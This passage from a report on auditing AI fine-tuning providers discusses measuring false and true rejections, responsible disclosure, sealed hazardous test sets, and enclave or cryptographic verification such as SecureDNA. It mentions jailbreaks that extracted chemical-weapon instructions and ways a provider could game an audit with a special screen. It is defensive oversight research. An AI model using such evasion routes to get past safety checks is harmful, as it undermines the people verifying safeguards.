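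thomas11, in *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, complained that OpenAI had found "harassment" in training data for a specialised computer language. By this account, OpenAI had wrongly flagged several of the customer's earlier jobs too, but those had cost about $5 each and this one $500. OpenAI's support chatbot explained that the company hadn't charged for the failed job. The customer had by then spent a week trying to start another one.

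Other customers couldn't find out what to change. *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (Cohen, 2024) describes a file that included scenes from films and television. Microsoft rejected it for violence without identifying any lines. Cohen removed everything that OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged, and Microsoft rejected the file again. Four months later, Microsoft's message to Ayala did include a count, 70, and a heading for line numbers. The auditor should record whether a provider identifies the lines, since identifying them makes a false rejection much easier to fix.

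In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer who had also used OpenAI's moderation tool wondered whether OpenAI adds up small risks across a whole file. The rejection message quoted in *Fine-tuning blocked* is compatible with that, but a customer can't tell from it whether OpenAI found too many examples that break the rules or an attempt to train a model that would break them.

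Some of the rejected files that users complain about may have broken a rule, and complaints don't show how often providers reject ordinary files. The auditor can measure that rate by submitting matched harmless files as controls, and should always publish it next to the rejection rate for harmful files.

A provider that rejected every file would score 100% on both rates and be useless to its customers. One that tossed a coin for each file would score about 50% on both. Subtracting one rate from the other shows how well a provider tells the files apart. The difference would be zero for the first provider and about zero for the second, and it is 71 percentage points for Provider K.

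The difference can't replace the two rates, though. A provider that stopped 91% of stand-ins and 20% of controls would also score 71 points. A government worried about misuse might prefer it to Provider K, but a business with ordinary data would be four times as likely to have a file rejected there.

To test appeals, the auditor can have every business whose control was rejected send the same short question to support. The main results should use the first verdict, because many real customers would give up after a rejection. The auditor can separately report how many rejections the provider reversed and how long the reversals took.

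### A one-page result for each provider

Most readers won't look through 1,200 job records. The auditor can publish the records as a data file, without the training files or account names, and summarise each provider on one page:

| Item | Provider K |
|---|---|
| Service tested | Supervised fine-tuning of one named model version, in one region, from new business accounts |
| Dates | Twelve weeks, with the first and last day |
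| Stand-ins stopped before release | 70 of 100 (95% interval 60% to 78%) |
| Stand-ins stopped, including monitoring | 76 of 100 (67% to 83%) |
| Controls stopped | 5 of 100 (2% to 11%) |
| Documented claims | Three tested, none contradicted |
| Jobs rerun after technical failures | 7 |
| Appeals | 5 sent, 2 rejections reversed, typical wait 6 days |
| Known limits | Harmless stand-ins about insults only; no evidence about weapons data |
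| Provider's reply | Up to 300 words, unedited |
| Changes since the test | Date and result of any retest |

STREAM is the closest existing reporting standard for these results, though it doesn't quite fit them. It is a checklist for reports on whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it with 23 experts and describe it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). Under STREAM, testers should report the exact model version, the number of test items, an example item, the number of runs, the statistical uncertainty, and any safeguards that were active during the test. They should also report which results would have contradicted their conclusions, whether they wrote this down beforehand, and whether anyone disagreed about the interpretation.

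All of this would be useful in a fine-tuning audit. But STREAM is for tests of what a model can do, so it has no entries for false rejections, the type of customer account or the check at which a job stopped. An auditor could add these to the STREAM items. Outsiders could then score the audit against the expanded list, much as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) did with three developers' model reports.

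McCaslin and colleagues also suggest that developers give an independent organisation, such as a government AI safety institute, any details that are too sensitive to publish, and include a statement from that organisation in the report. In a fine-tuning audit, the second auditor who inspects the withheld files could supply this statement. However, McCaslin and colleagues point out that STREAM assesses only the reporting, so an audit could satisfy every item and still be a bad test because its stand-ins predict nothing about harmful files.

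### Private notice and the right of reply

Providers should see their results before the public does, because they may find mistakes and may need time to fix a weakness. Security researchers have traditionally kept a flaw secret for a few months while the company fixes it, and then published (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*).

They argue that AI companies have moved away from this. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay outsiders to find ways around their safeguards against weapons misuse, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements with no end date. Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws the company has already fixed. An auditor who signed a similar agreement could lose the right to publish, so the terms for private notice should include a fixed publication date.

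The auditor also has to keep to the date if a provider doesn't respond. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a technique that got its model to give instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The senior contacts the auditor recruits before the test should make such silence less likely.

A workable timetable is:

1. **Day 0.** The auditor sends every provider its own page and job records on the same day, with the reason for each outcome code.
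2. **Day 21.** Providers' corrections are due, with evidence. For example, a provider's logs might show that an unexplained failure was really a policy rejection.
3. **Day 90.** The time to fix weaknesses ends. A provider that has made changes can ask for a retest with unused files.
4. **Day 100.** The auditor publishes every page at once, with the replies and any retests.

Ninety days is close to what the MIT researchers allowed DNA companies. If the auditor and a provider disagree about a code, an independent expert should decide and correct any mistake, but the provider shouldn't be able to veto a result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose this kind of appeal for cases where a company grades flaws in its own product, and an auditor's judgements need to be open to appeal too.

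When a provider passes a retest, auditors should publish both the original result and the new one. For example, a provider might stop 20% of stand-ins in March and 80% in June. A customer choosing a provider in July mainly needs the June figure, but the March figure shows what the provider was offering before the audit.

If the audit uncovers a flaw that affects several companies, such as a fault in a screen they all license, the auditor needs to tell all of them. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI for this purpose. It puts a report into a standard format so the sender can pass it on to several developers and coordinating organisations. Each report describes a single problem, so it can't replace the results page.

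### Whether to name the providers

The main argument against naming providers is that a list of weak safeguards tells people with bad intentions where to go. A provider that expects bad publicity may also ban testing in its terms of service or reject the use of markers and invented rules. Naming can be unfair if the sample is small, because readers will remember that Provider B came last but not that its interval overlapped with everyone else's.

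If audit results are anonymous, a business can't use them to choose a safer provider, and each company can assume that the bad results belong to someone else. Governments would also struggle to tell whether a particular company's claims are true. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a central organisation to publish how often each model's safeguards fail, how serious the failures are, and how long the repairs take. FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, already names the companies in its ranking of released models.

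Publishing the list could still help attackers after the 90 days, but probably only a little, because anyone can open an account and find out what a provider accepts, often for a few dollars a job. Knowing which subjects each provider misses would help attackers much more, so the auditor can publish the overall rates and withhold results for individual families while the weaknesses remain.

No study appears to have measured whether naming AI providers makes them improve their safeguards. The auditor could gather some evidence by repeating the audit a year later with new files, although a provider might have improved for other reasons. On balance, the auditor should name every provider and group them in bands instead of ranking them. If a provider fixes a serious weakness within the 90 days, its page should include the date of the repair.

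## Checking claims that need hazardous data

Suppose a provider claims that it blocks training data on biological weapons. Stand-in data can't verify this, because a screen that stops insults and instructions for fictional machines may still accept a file about growing a real pathogen. Someone has to test the screen with real hazardous data.

The auditor and the small businesses behind the mystery-shopper accounts shouldn't hold the hazardous files, because they have no safe place to keep them and might break the law by having them. A custodian can instead hold the files as a sealed dataset that neither the auditor's staff nor the public sees. The auditor learns only how many files the provider blocked.

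The provider must not train on the files it accepts, because that would create the kind of model its safeguards are meant to prevent. A sealed dataset can therefore test a data screen but not a post-training check. The auditor could test that check with a harmful model that already exists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors sometimes need versions of a model without its guardrails, and a provider that has one could run its post-training check on it. A check that passed this model would clearly be too weak, but one that stopped it might still miss subtler damage.

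### Who could hold the data

Companies that make DNA to order also need hazardous test data, and workshops described in EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025) discussed who should look after it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had built a set of 1,000 DNA sequences, half dangerous and half harmless, and sent some of them without labels to developers of screening tools. All the sequences came from public databases, so they were less sensitive than weapons instructions would be.

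NIST's first test set counted all sequences from regulated pathogens as dangerous, but many were harmless and the tools passed them. NIST then narrowed the set to sequences with clearer links to disease. A custodian of fine-tuning data should have experts agree on whether each file is dangerous before testing, or providers could fairly dispute their results.

NIST's researchers proposed that a company should pass if it caught at least 95% of the dangerous sequences and classified at least 75% of all sequences correctly. In a test with 500 dangerous and 500 harmless sequences, a company that caught 475 dangerous ones would need to classify only 275 harmless ones correctly to reach 750. It could therefore pass while rejecting the other 225 harmless sequences, or 45%. A custodian should include sealed matched controls, such as ordinary biology lessons, and set a separate limit on false rejections.

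Some workshop participants wanted a government agency to run the test because companies would have more confidence in the result, but no agency had the money and staff. NIST's funding was about to run out, and a bill that would have given it $5 million a year didn't pass. Most participants preferred the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that foreign companies might trust more. IBBIS also develops a free screening tool, which some saw as a conflict of interest, but the participants didn't consider this disqualifying.

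A government laboratory seems a better choice than a nonprofit for holding weapons instructions, since it may already have secure rooms and legal authority to keep them. A nonprofit could hold less dangerous files and might find it easier to work with providers abroad.

IBBIS already controls access to hazardous data from a study in *Science*. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) found that DNA-screening tools missed thousands of dangerous proteins redesigned with AI, and the researchers helped to update the tools. *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the work, according to The Tech (2025). The researchers then sorted the data and code into tiers by hazard so that they could share details without publishing them all, according to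 Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. Scientists who want access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do, and an expert committee reviews each request.

A sealed dataset for fine-tuning could have three tiers:

| Tier | Who has access | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Number of files, broad subjects, languages, pass marks and hashes |
| Restricted | A second auditor, under a confidentiality agreement | Experts' ratings, how often they agreed, and the test procedure |
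| Sealed | A few cleared reviewers, on the custodian's premises | The files |

The custodian also needs rules for its own staff:

- They collect existing material and don't write new hazardous instructions.
- They keep the files on computers without a network connection, and it takes two people to open them.
- They have no financial ties to the providers and don't sell a data screen.
- They release totals only, because a list of verdicts could help someone work out what a provider misses.
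- They delete the dataset on a fixed date unless an outside committee renews it.

The dataset should also be small. EBRC warns that a database containing only dangerous sequences can be more hazardous than the public databases they came from, especially if it includes detailed notes. The same is probably true of a well-organised collection of weapons instructions.

### Fixing the test set in advance

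A custodian could secretly swap in easier files for a provider it liked. To rule this out, the custodian can publish a hash before the first test, as the auditor does for the stand-ins, but with a random number added:

h = H(r ‖ D)

D is the dataset, r is a long random number, ‖ joins them end to end, and H is the hash function. After the test, cleared reviewers visit the custodian, receive r and D, and recalculate h.

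The random number keeps outsiders from guessing. Without it, anyone who suspected that D contained a particular document could hash that document and compare the result. Short entries are even easier to guess. If the custodian published a plain hash of each file's label, "hazardous" or "harmless", two guesses would reveal the label. With 256 random bits added, an attacker would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ values of r for each guess.

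A matching hash proves only that D hasn't changed since the custodian published h. The files might still be harmless, mislabelled or already known to the provider. The custodian might have sent the provider something else, or published hashes of several datasets and later revealed the one with the most convenient result. The reviewers therefore need the custodian's upload records too, and the public plan should allow only one hash per test.

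*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a different use of hashes: testing what AI models know about dangerous subjects. Experts publish their questions in readable form but only hashes of the answers. Anyone can then hash a model's answer and see whether it matches the published hash, without learning an answer the model didn't already know.

Bricman adds the question to the answer before hashing. This stops attackers from preparing one table of hashes that works for every question, but they can still guess answers because the question is public. Bricman therefore recommends obscure answers and a deliberately slow hash that takes about a minute to compute. At that speed, trying 10,000 chemical names would take one processor core about a week. The method suits exact answers such as names, but it couldn't hide the correct verdict on a training file, because the verdict has only two possible values.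 It also can't ensure that test-takers are honest.

### A witnessed run at the provider

The simplest way to use a sealed dataset is to bring it to the provider. An engineer copies the production data screen onto a computer with no network connection, and the custodian loads the files from an encrypted drive. The auditor watches the program run and writes down the totals. Then the custodian wipes the computer or takes its disks away.

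Brundage and colleagues recommend borrowing "clean rooms" and "clean teams" from company mergers, where selected people examine confidential information but take no part in decisions it could influence. In an audit, the engineers who help with the run shouldn't also train the data screen, because they might teach it to recognise the test files.

A witnessed run requires no new technology and little more than travel and a few days of work. But the provider knows the date and could install a stricter screen than the one it uses for customers. The custodian also has to trust the provider not to copy the files. Some screens may not work without a network connection, because they send text to other services for classification.

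### An authorised channel

The custodian can instead upload the files through the provider's normal service. The provider's senior contact approves an account for this and has engineers block its jobs from starting training. The data screen checks each file as usual. The custodian counts the accepted files and gives the auditor the total, and the provider deletes all the uploaded files.

This comes closest to testing what a customer would experience, and it's cheap because the provider never trains a model. However, the provider's computers receive readable files, and staff who review rejected uploads may see them. The provider also has to label the account to block it, and could use that label to apply a stricter screen. To make this harder, the provider should apply the block only after screening the upload, and the screen shouldn't have access to the list of blocked accounts. An outsider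 would need to inspect the provider's software to confirm either.

The worst outcome would be that the block on training fails and the provider trains on a hazardous file. The custodian should first upload harmless files and check that each one passes the data screen but that training never starts. The custodian should also get permission from the authorities, as the MIT researchers did before ordering fragments of the 1918 influenza virus.

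### A secure enclave

An enclave is a shielded part of a computer whose memory is encrypted, so even the computer's owner can't read it. A provider can put its screen into an enclave and a custodian can add the sealed files, without either seeing what the other put in.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for testing AI models this way. For a data screen, the steps would be:

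1. The enclave starts, and its chip signs a statement of exactly which software is running. This is an attestation.
2. The provider and the custodian check the attestation. Each then encrypts its material so that only this enclave can open it.
3. The enclave runs the screen on the files in a sandbox, which keeps the screen's code from interfering with the rest of the test.
4. The enclave releases a single total, together with signed hashes of the screen, the test program and the dataset.
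5. A public log stores the total and the hashes.

Both sides have to trust the company that makes the hardware, which was Amazon Web Services in the prototype. They could repeat the test on several companies' hardware so readers could choose which result to trust, but that would put the files at greater risk, because a breach of any one enclave would leak them.

The prototype ran a small, compressed version of Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and handled 1.84 tokens a second, compared with $0.12 and 202 tokens a second for the same model, uncompressed, on a graphics chip outside an enclave. At the prototype's speed, screening 40 files of 15,000 tokens each would take almost four days but cost only about $35. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips with built-in enclaves to cut the extra cost to about five times that of ordinary use. The engineering work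 would probably cost far more than the computing.

The technology is still some way from routine use. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial by the nonprofit OpenMined with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, which used enclaves on Nvidia H100 chips, but only for small systems that weren't in commercial use. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked industry and government experts what AI security most needs. Wider use of enclaves ranked fourth in importance and protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh, though some of the researchers work for a firm that sells such audits.

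An enclave can only test software that can run inside it. If a provider's real decisions also depend on a customer's history or a human reviewer, the test will cover only part of the safeguard.

### Private matching in SecureDNA

Cryptography can also compare two secret collections without an enclave. The best working example is SecureDNA, a free system for screening DNA orders, developed by the researchers behind the 1918 influenza test. It was still available in April 2026, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

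A DNA company wants to know whether an order contains a dangerous sequence, but the order may be a trade secret, and the list of dangerous sequences could help someone evade screening. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) explains how SecureDNA protects both. Its curators cut dangerous sequences into short overlapping pieces, such as 30 DNA letters long. They add predicted variants of some pieces and remove any piece that also appears in harmless DNA. The company's software cuts up the order in the same way and looks for exact matches.

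Plain hashes wouldn't keep the pieces secret, because a computer could try every possible short sequence. SecureDNA therefore mixes a secret key into each hash. The company could use this key to explore the list of dangerous sequences, and the database operator could use it to decode orders, so separate keyservers hold the key and limit how many hashes anyone can request.

The company also has to get its hashes without showing the keyservers its order. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) set out the calculation in an earlier version of the paper. The company turns a piece x into a number-like value M(x), chooses a random number β, and sends the keyservers

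X = M(x)^β

They raise this to the power κ and return it, and the company removes β:

(X^κ)^(1/β) = M(x)^κ

The keyservers see only X, which looks random, and the company never learns κ. In a toy version, each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 23. Let M(x) be 4, β be 3 and κ be 5. The company calculates 4³ = 64 and sends the remainder, 18. The keyservers calculate 18⁵ and return the remainder, 3. In this system, raising a number to the power 4 undoes raising it to the power 3, so the company calculates 3⁴ = 81, which leaves 12. That is also the remainder of 4⁵ = 1,024, which the company couldn't have calculated directly without κ.

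SecureDNA splits the key among five keyservers, any three of which can answer a request together, and renews their shares every week or two. An attacker would have to break into three of them between renewals to get the key. The database operator receives the finished hashes and reports any matches, but cannot read the order or the list. It also signs a dated record of how many pieces it checked and against which version of the database.

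Baum and colleagues ran more than 150,000 real orders through SecureDNA. It recommended refusing 0.27% of them and missed none of the controlled sequences in the sample. Thirty of the refusals were false alarms, or about one for every 5,000 orders screened. The developers reported these figures themselves, and they estimate that hosting the central servers costs $15,000 to $30,000 a year.

Although SecureDNA's cryptography was sound, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, found that its servers never properly confirmed who was contacting them, which could have let an attacker get around the limit on requests. SecureDNA fixed this in version 1.1.0. An auditor who adopts a similar system should budget for an outside security review.

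SecureDNA also can't stop a company from making DNA that it never submitted for screening. Baum and colleagues assume that companies want to avoid dangerous orders and will follow the procedure. A fine-tuning provider could similarly get a signed record for one file and train on another.

Exact matching would work less well for training files, because people can word the same instructions in many ways, but it could still find verbatim copies of known hazardous documents. It might be more useful for checking whether a sealed test file has leaked into the data a provider uses to train its screen. The provider and the custodian could run this check without showing each other their files.

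### A proof of the result

A provider could also publish a hash of its screen, run the screen on a file, and produce a mathematical proof that the program with that hash gave the reported verdict. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the program. They would have to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it, but not a hardware maker.

Researchers have built systems that prove what an AI model produced, but Schnabl and colleagues describe them as orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. Nobody appears to have built one for a fine-tuning provider's data screen.

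Producing a proof also normally requires access to both the screen and the file, so either the provider sees the hazardous data or the custodian gets a copy of the screen. The provider and custodian could produce the proof inside an enclave, but they would still have to trust the hardware maker with their secrets.

| Arrangement | Who can read the files | Whom to trust | Main cost | Main way to fail | Status |
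|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witnessed run | Custodian, and possibly the provider's engineers | Provider | A few days of staff time | The provider installs a stricter screen | Possible now |
| Authorised channel | Custodian and provider | Provider and custodian | Staff time and a training block | The provider treats the account differently, or the block fails | Proposal |
| Enclave | Custodian only | Hardware maker | Engineering | Someone breaks the enclave | Prototype and small trials |
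| Private matching | Custodian only | Most of the keyservers, and the provider to submit the real file | Servers and a security review | It misses reworded text | In use for DNA, not for training files |
| Proof | Whoever produces it | The mathematics and its software | Very slow computing | The provider uses another screen for customers | Research systems for AI models |

The authorised channel is probably the best choice for a first sealed test because it uses the provider's normal service. If a provider won't let hazardous files onto its servers, a witnessed run is the practical alternative. An enclave would protect the files better once it can run a full commercial screen.

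### A calibration study

Sealed tests are too risky and laborious to run for every provider, model and subject. A calibration study can show when harmless stand-ins are good enough to replace them. The auditor submits stand-ins on several subjects, the custodian submits sealed files on the same subjects, and the two compare detection rates.

In this hypothetical example, two providers each receive 40 stand-ins and 40 sealed files per subject. The stand-ins on violence are mild policy violations. The stand-ins on other subjects use made-up rules, such as a ban on instructions for growing a fictional microbe.

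| Subject | Provider P: stand-ins stopped | Provider P: sealed files stopped | Provider Q: stand-ins stopped | Provider Q: sealed files stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 36 (90%) | 37 (93%) | 35 (88%) | 36 (90%) |
| Malware | 28 (70%) | 30 (75%) | 30 (75%) | 12 (30%) |
| Chemical weapons | 32 (80%) | 33 (83%) | 33 (83%) | 20 (50%) |
| Biological weapons | 24 (60%) | 26 (65%) | 34 (85%) | 8 (20%) |
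| All subjects | 120 of 160 (75%) | 126 of 160 (79%) | 132 of 160 (83%) | 76 of 160 (48%) |

Provider P's two rates differ by at most five percentage points. Provider Q's are close for violence but differ by 65 points for biological weapons. An audit that used only stand-ins would have ranked Q slightly above P, although P stops far more of the dangerous files.

Even if Q's screen was trained equally thoroughly on both, it may have learned to spot the fictional microbe's name but not dangerous biology. The auditor should publish Q's sealed results and stop using its stand-ins, which are based on invented rules, as evidence about real weapons data.

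For Provider P, the auditor can use stand-ins with more confidence, but 40 files per subject leave a lot of uncertainty. P's five-point difference on biological weapons has a 95% interval of about −16 to +26 points. Q's difference is too large to be due to chance, since the intervals for its two rates are 71% to 93% and 10% to 35%.

P's good match is not evidence about a third provider with a different screen, and it may no longer hold once P updates its own screen. The auditor should repeat the study after any major update.

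In DNA screening, results from one kind of test sequence carry over to another for some tools but not others. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested four tools that could all recognise short fragments of natural dangerous sequences. On fragments of sequences redesigned with AI, two of the tools did about as well as they had on the full-length versions. A third missed many dangerous fragments, and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones. Newer versions of the last two did better. The data are still available only on request through IBBIS.

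Researchers sometimes have to rely on harmless substitutes alone. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) made harmless proteins in the laboratory to judge whether AI-redesigned dangerous ones would work. They concluded that the design tools couldn't yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept working and escaped screening. This conclusion applies to toxins only if they behave like the harmless proteins, which is the kind of assumption a calibration study tests.

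### Access and independence

A provider is unlikely to let outsiders run these tests without clear rules. Brundage and colleagues propose such rules for audits of leading AI companies, with four levels of assurance. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Access | Cost | Problems it can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions and some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Glaring gaps |
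| 2, moderate | Months | Internal documents, logs, staff interviews, and the ability to switch off safeguards | $1 million or more | Negligence and cherry-picked results |
| 3, high | Several years | Everything relevant to safety | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment |
| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception |

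In January 2026, they considered only the first level achievable immediately. They recommend it for all frontier developers, and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At the fourth level, they say, an auditor could, for example, determine whether a company is obeying agreed limits on fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities, even if the company is trying to cheat.

These levels apply to audits of whole companies, so testing one claim about a data screen should cost much less. An auditor who used only mystery-shopper accounts would have less access than the first level requires. A witnessed run with staff interviews and access to logs would be closer to the second level. The auditor should state what the test couldn't rule out. For a witnessed run, that includes the possibility that the provider deliberately installed a special screen for the test.

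Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own methods, and want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test data without permission. If a company refuses access without good reason, the auditor should treat that as a bad sign. For a fine-tuning provider, the auditor could write, "The provider claims to block weapons data but declined a sealed test." Calling the claim false would go too far, since the provider may have declined because of legal concerns about the files.

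Auditors also need to be independent. In the proposal, a lead auditor owns no shares in the company, sells it no consulting, and receives the same payment whatever the result. Auditors in other industries often consider their independence threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of their income. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this limit may be hard to meet with so few frontier developers. People who move between AI companies and auditors should wait before working on related audits.

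Even a fixed fee can influence an auditor that hopes the company will hire it again. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for payment methods that don't make auditors depend on the companies they audit. One option for fine-tuning would be a fund that each provider pays into according to its size, run by a body that chooses both the auditor and the custodian.

### Whether customers get the tested screen

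A sealed test is of little use if the provider checks customers' files with a different screen. This can happen without dishonesty. Brundage and colleagues warn of "configuration drift", where a company changes a filter or threshold after an audit and the old result no longer applies. Similarly, EBRC's workshop participants wanted to test DNA companies as well as the developers of their screening tools, because companies can change a tool's settings.

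The auditor can compare the two screens using harmless files. During the week of the sealed test, the custodian runs a set of borderline stand-ins through the tested screen, and mystery-shopper accounts upload the same files. If the screens would disagree on a share d of such files, the chance that n files all get matching verdicts is

(1 − d)ⁿ

If the screens disagree on 10% of such files, the auditor would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one disagreement by testing 30 files, because 0.9³⁰ is about 0.04. This assumes each screen always gives a file the same verdict. If verdicts vary, the auditor first has to measure how often the tested screen gives different verdicts on the same file.

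Matching verdicts on harmless files don't prove that the screens are identical, because the provider might have changed only the part that deals with biology. A signed record for every customer's job would be stronger evidence. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype does something similar for AI models. It checks the model's hash against the public log and gives users a signed confirmation that their answer came from the audited model. A provider could likewise run its data screen in an enclave and give each customer a signed record containing the hashes of the screen and the training file.

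The mystery shoppers could then compare their records with the log. A different hash would show that the provider had changed its screen, perhaps for a harmless update, and the auditor would mark the sealed result as out of date until the custodian repeated the test. The provider would also have to link the record to the training job, for example by having the training system refuse any file without a record. Otherwise the provider could screen a customer's file properly and still train on it if it failed.
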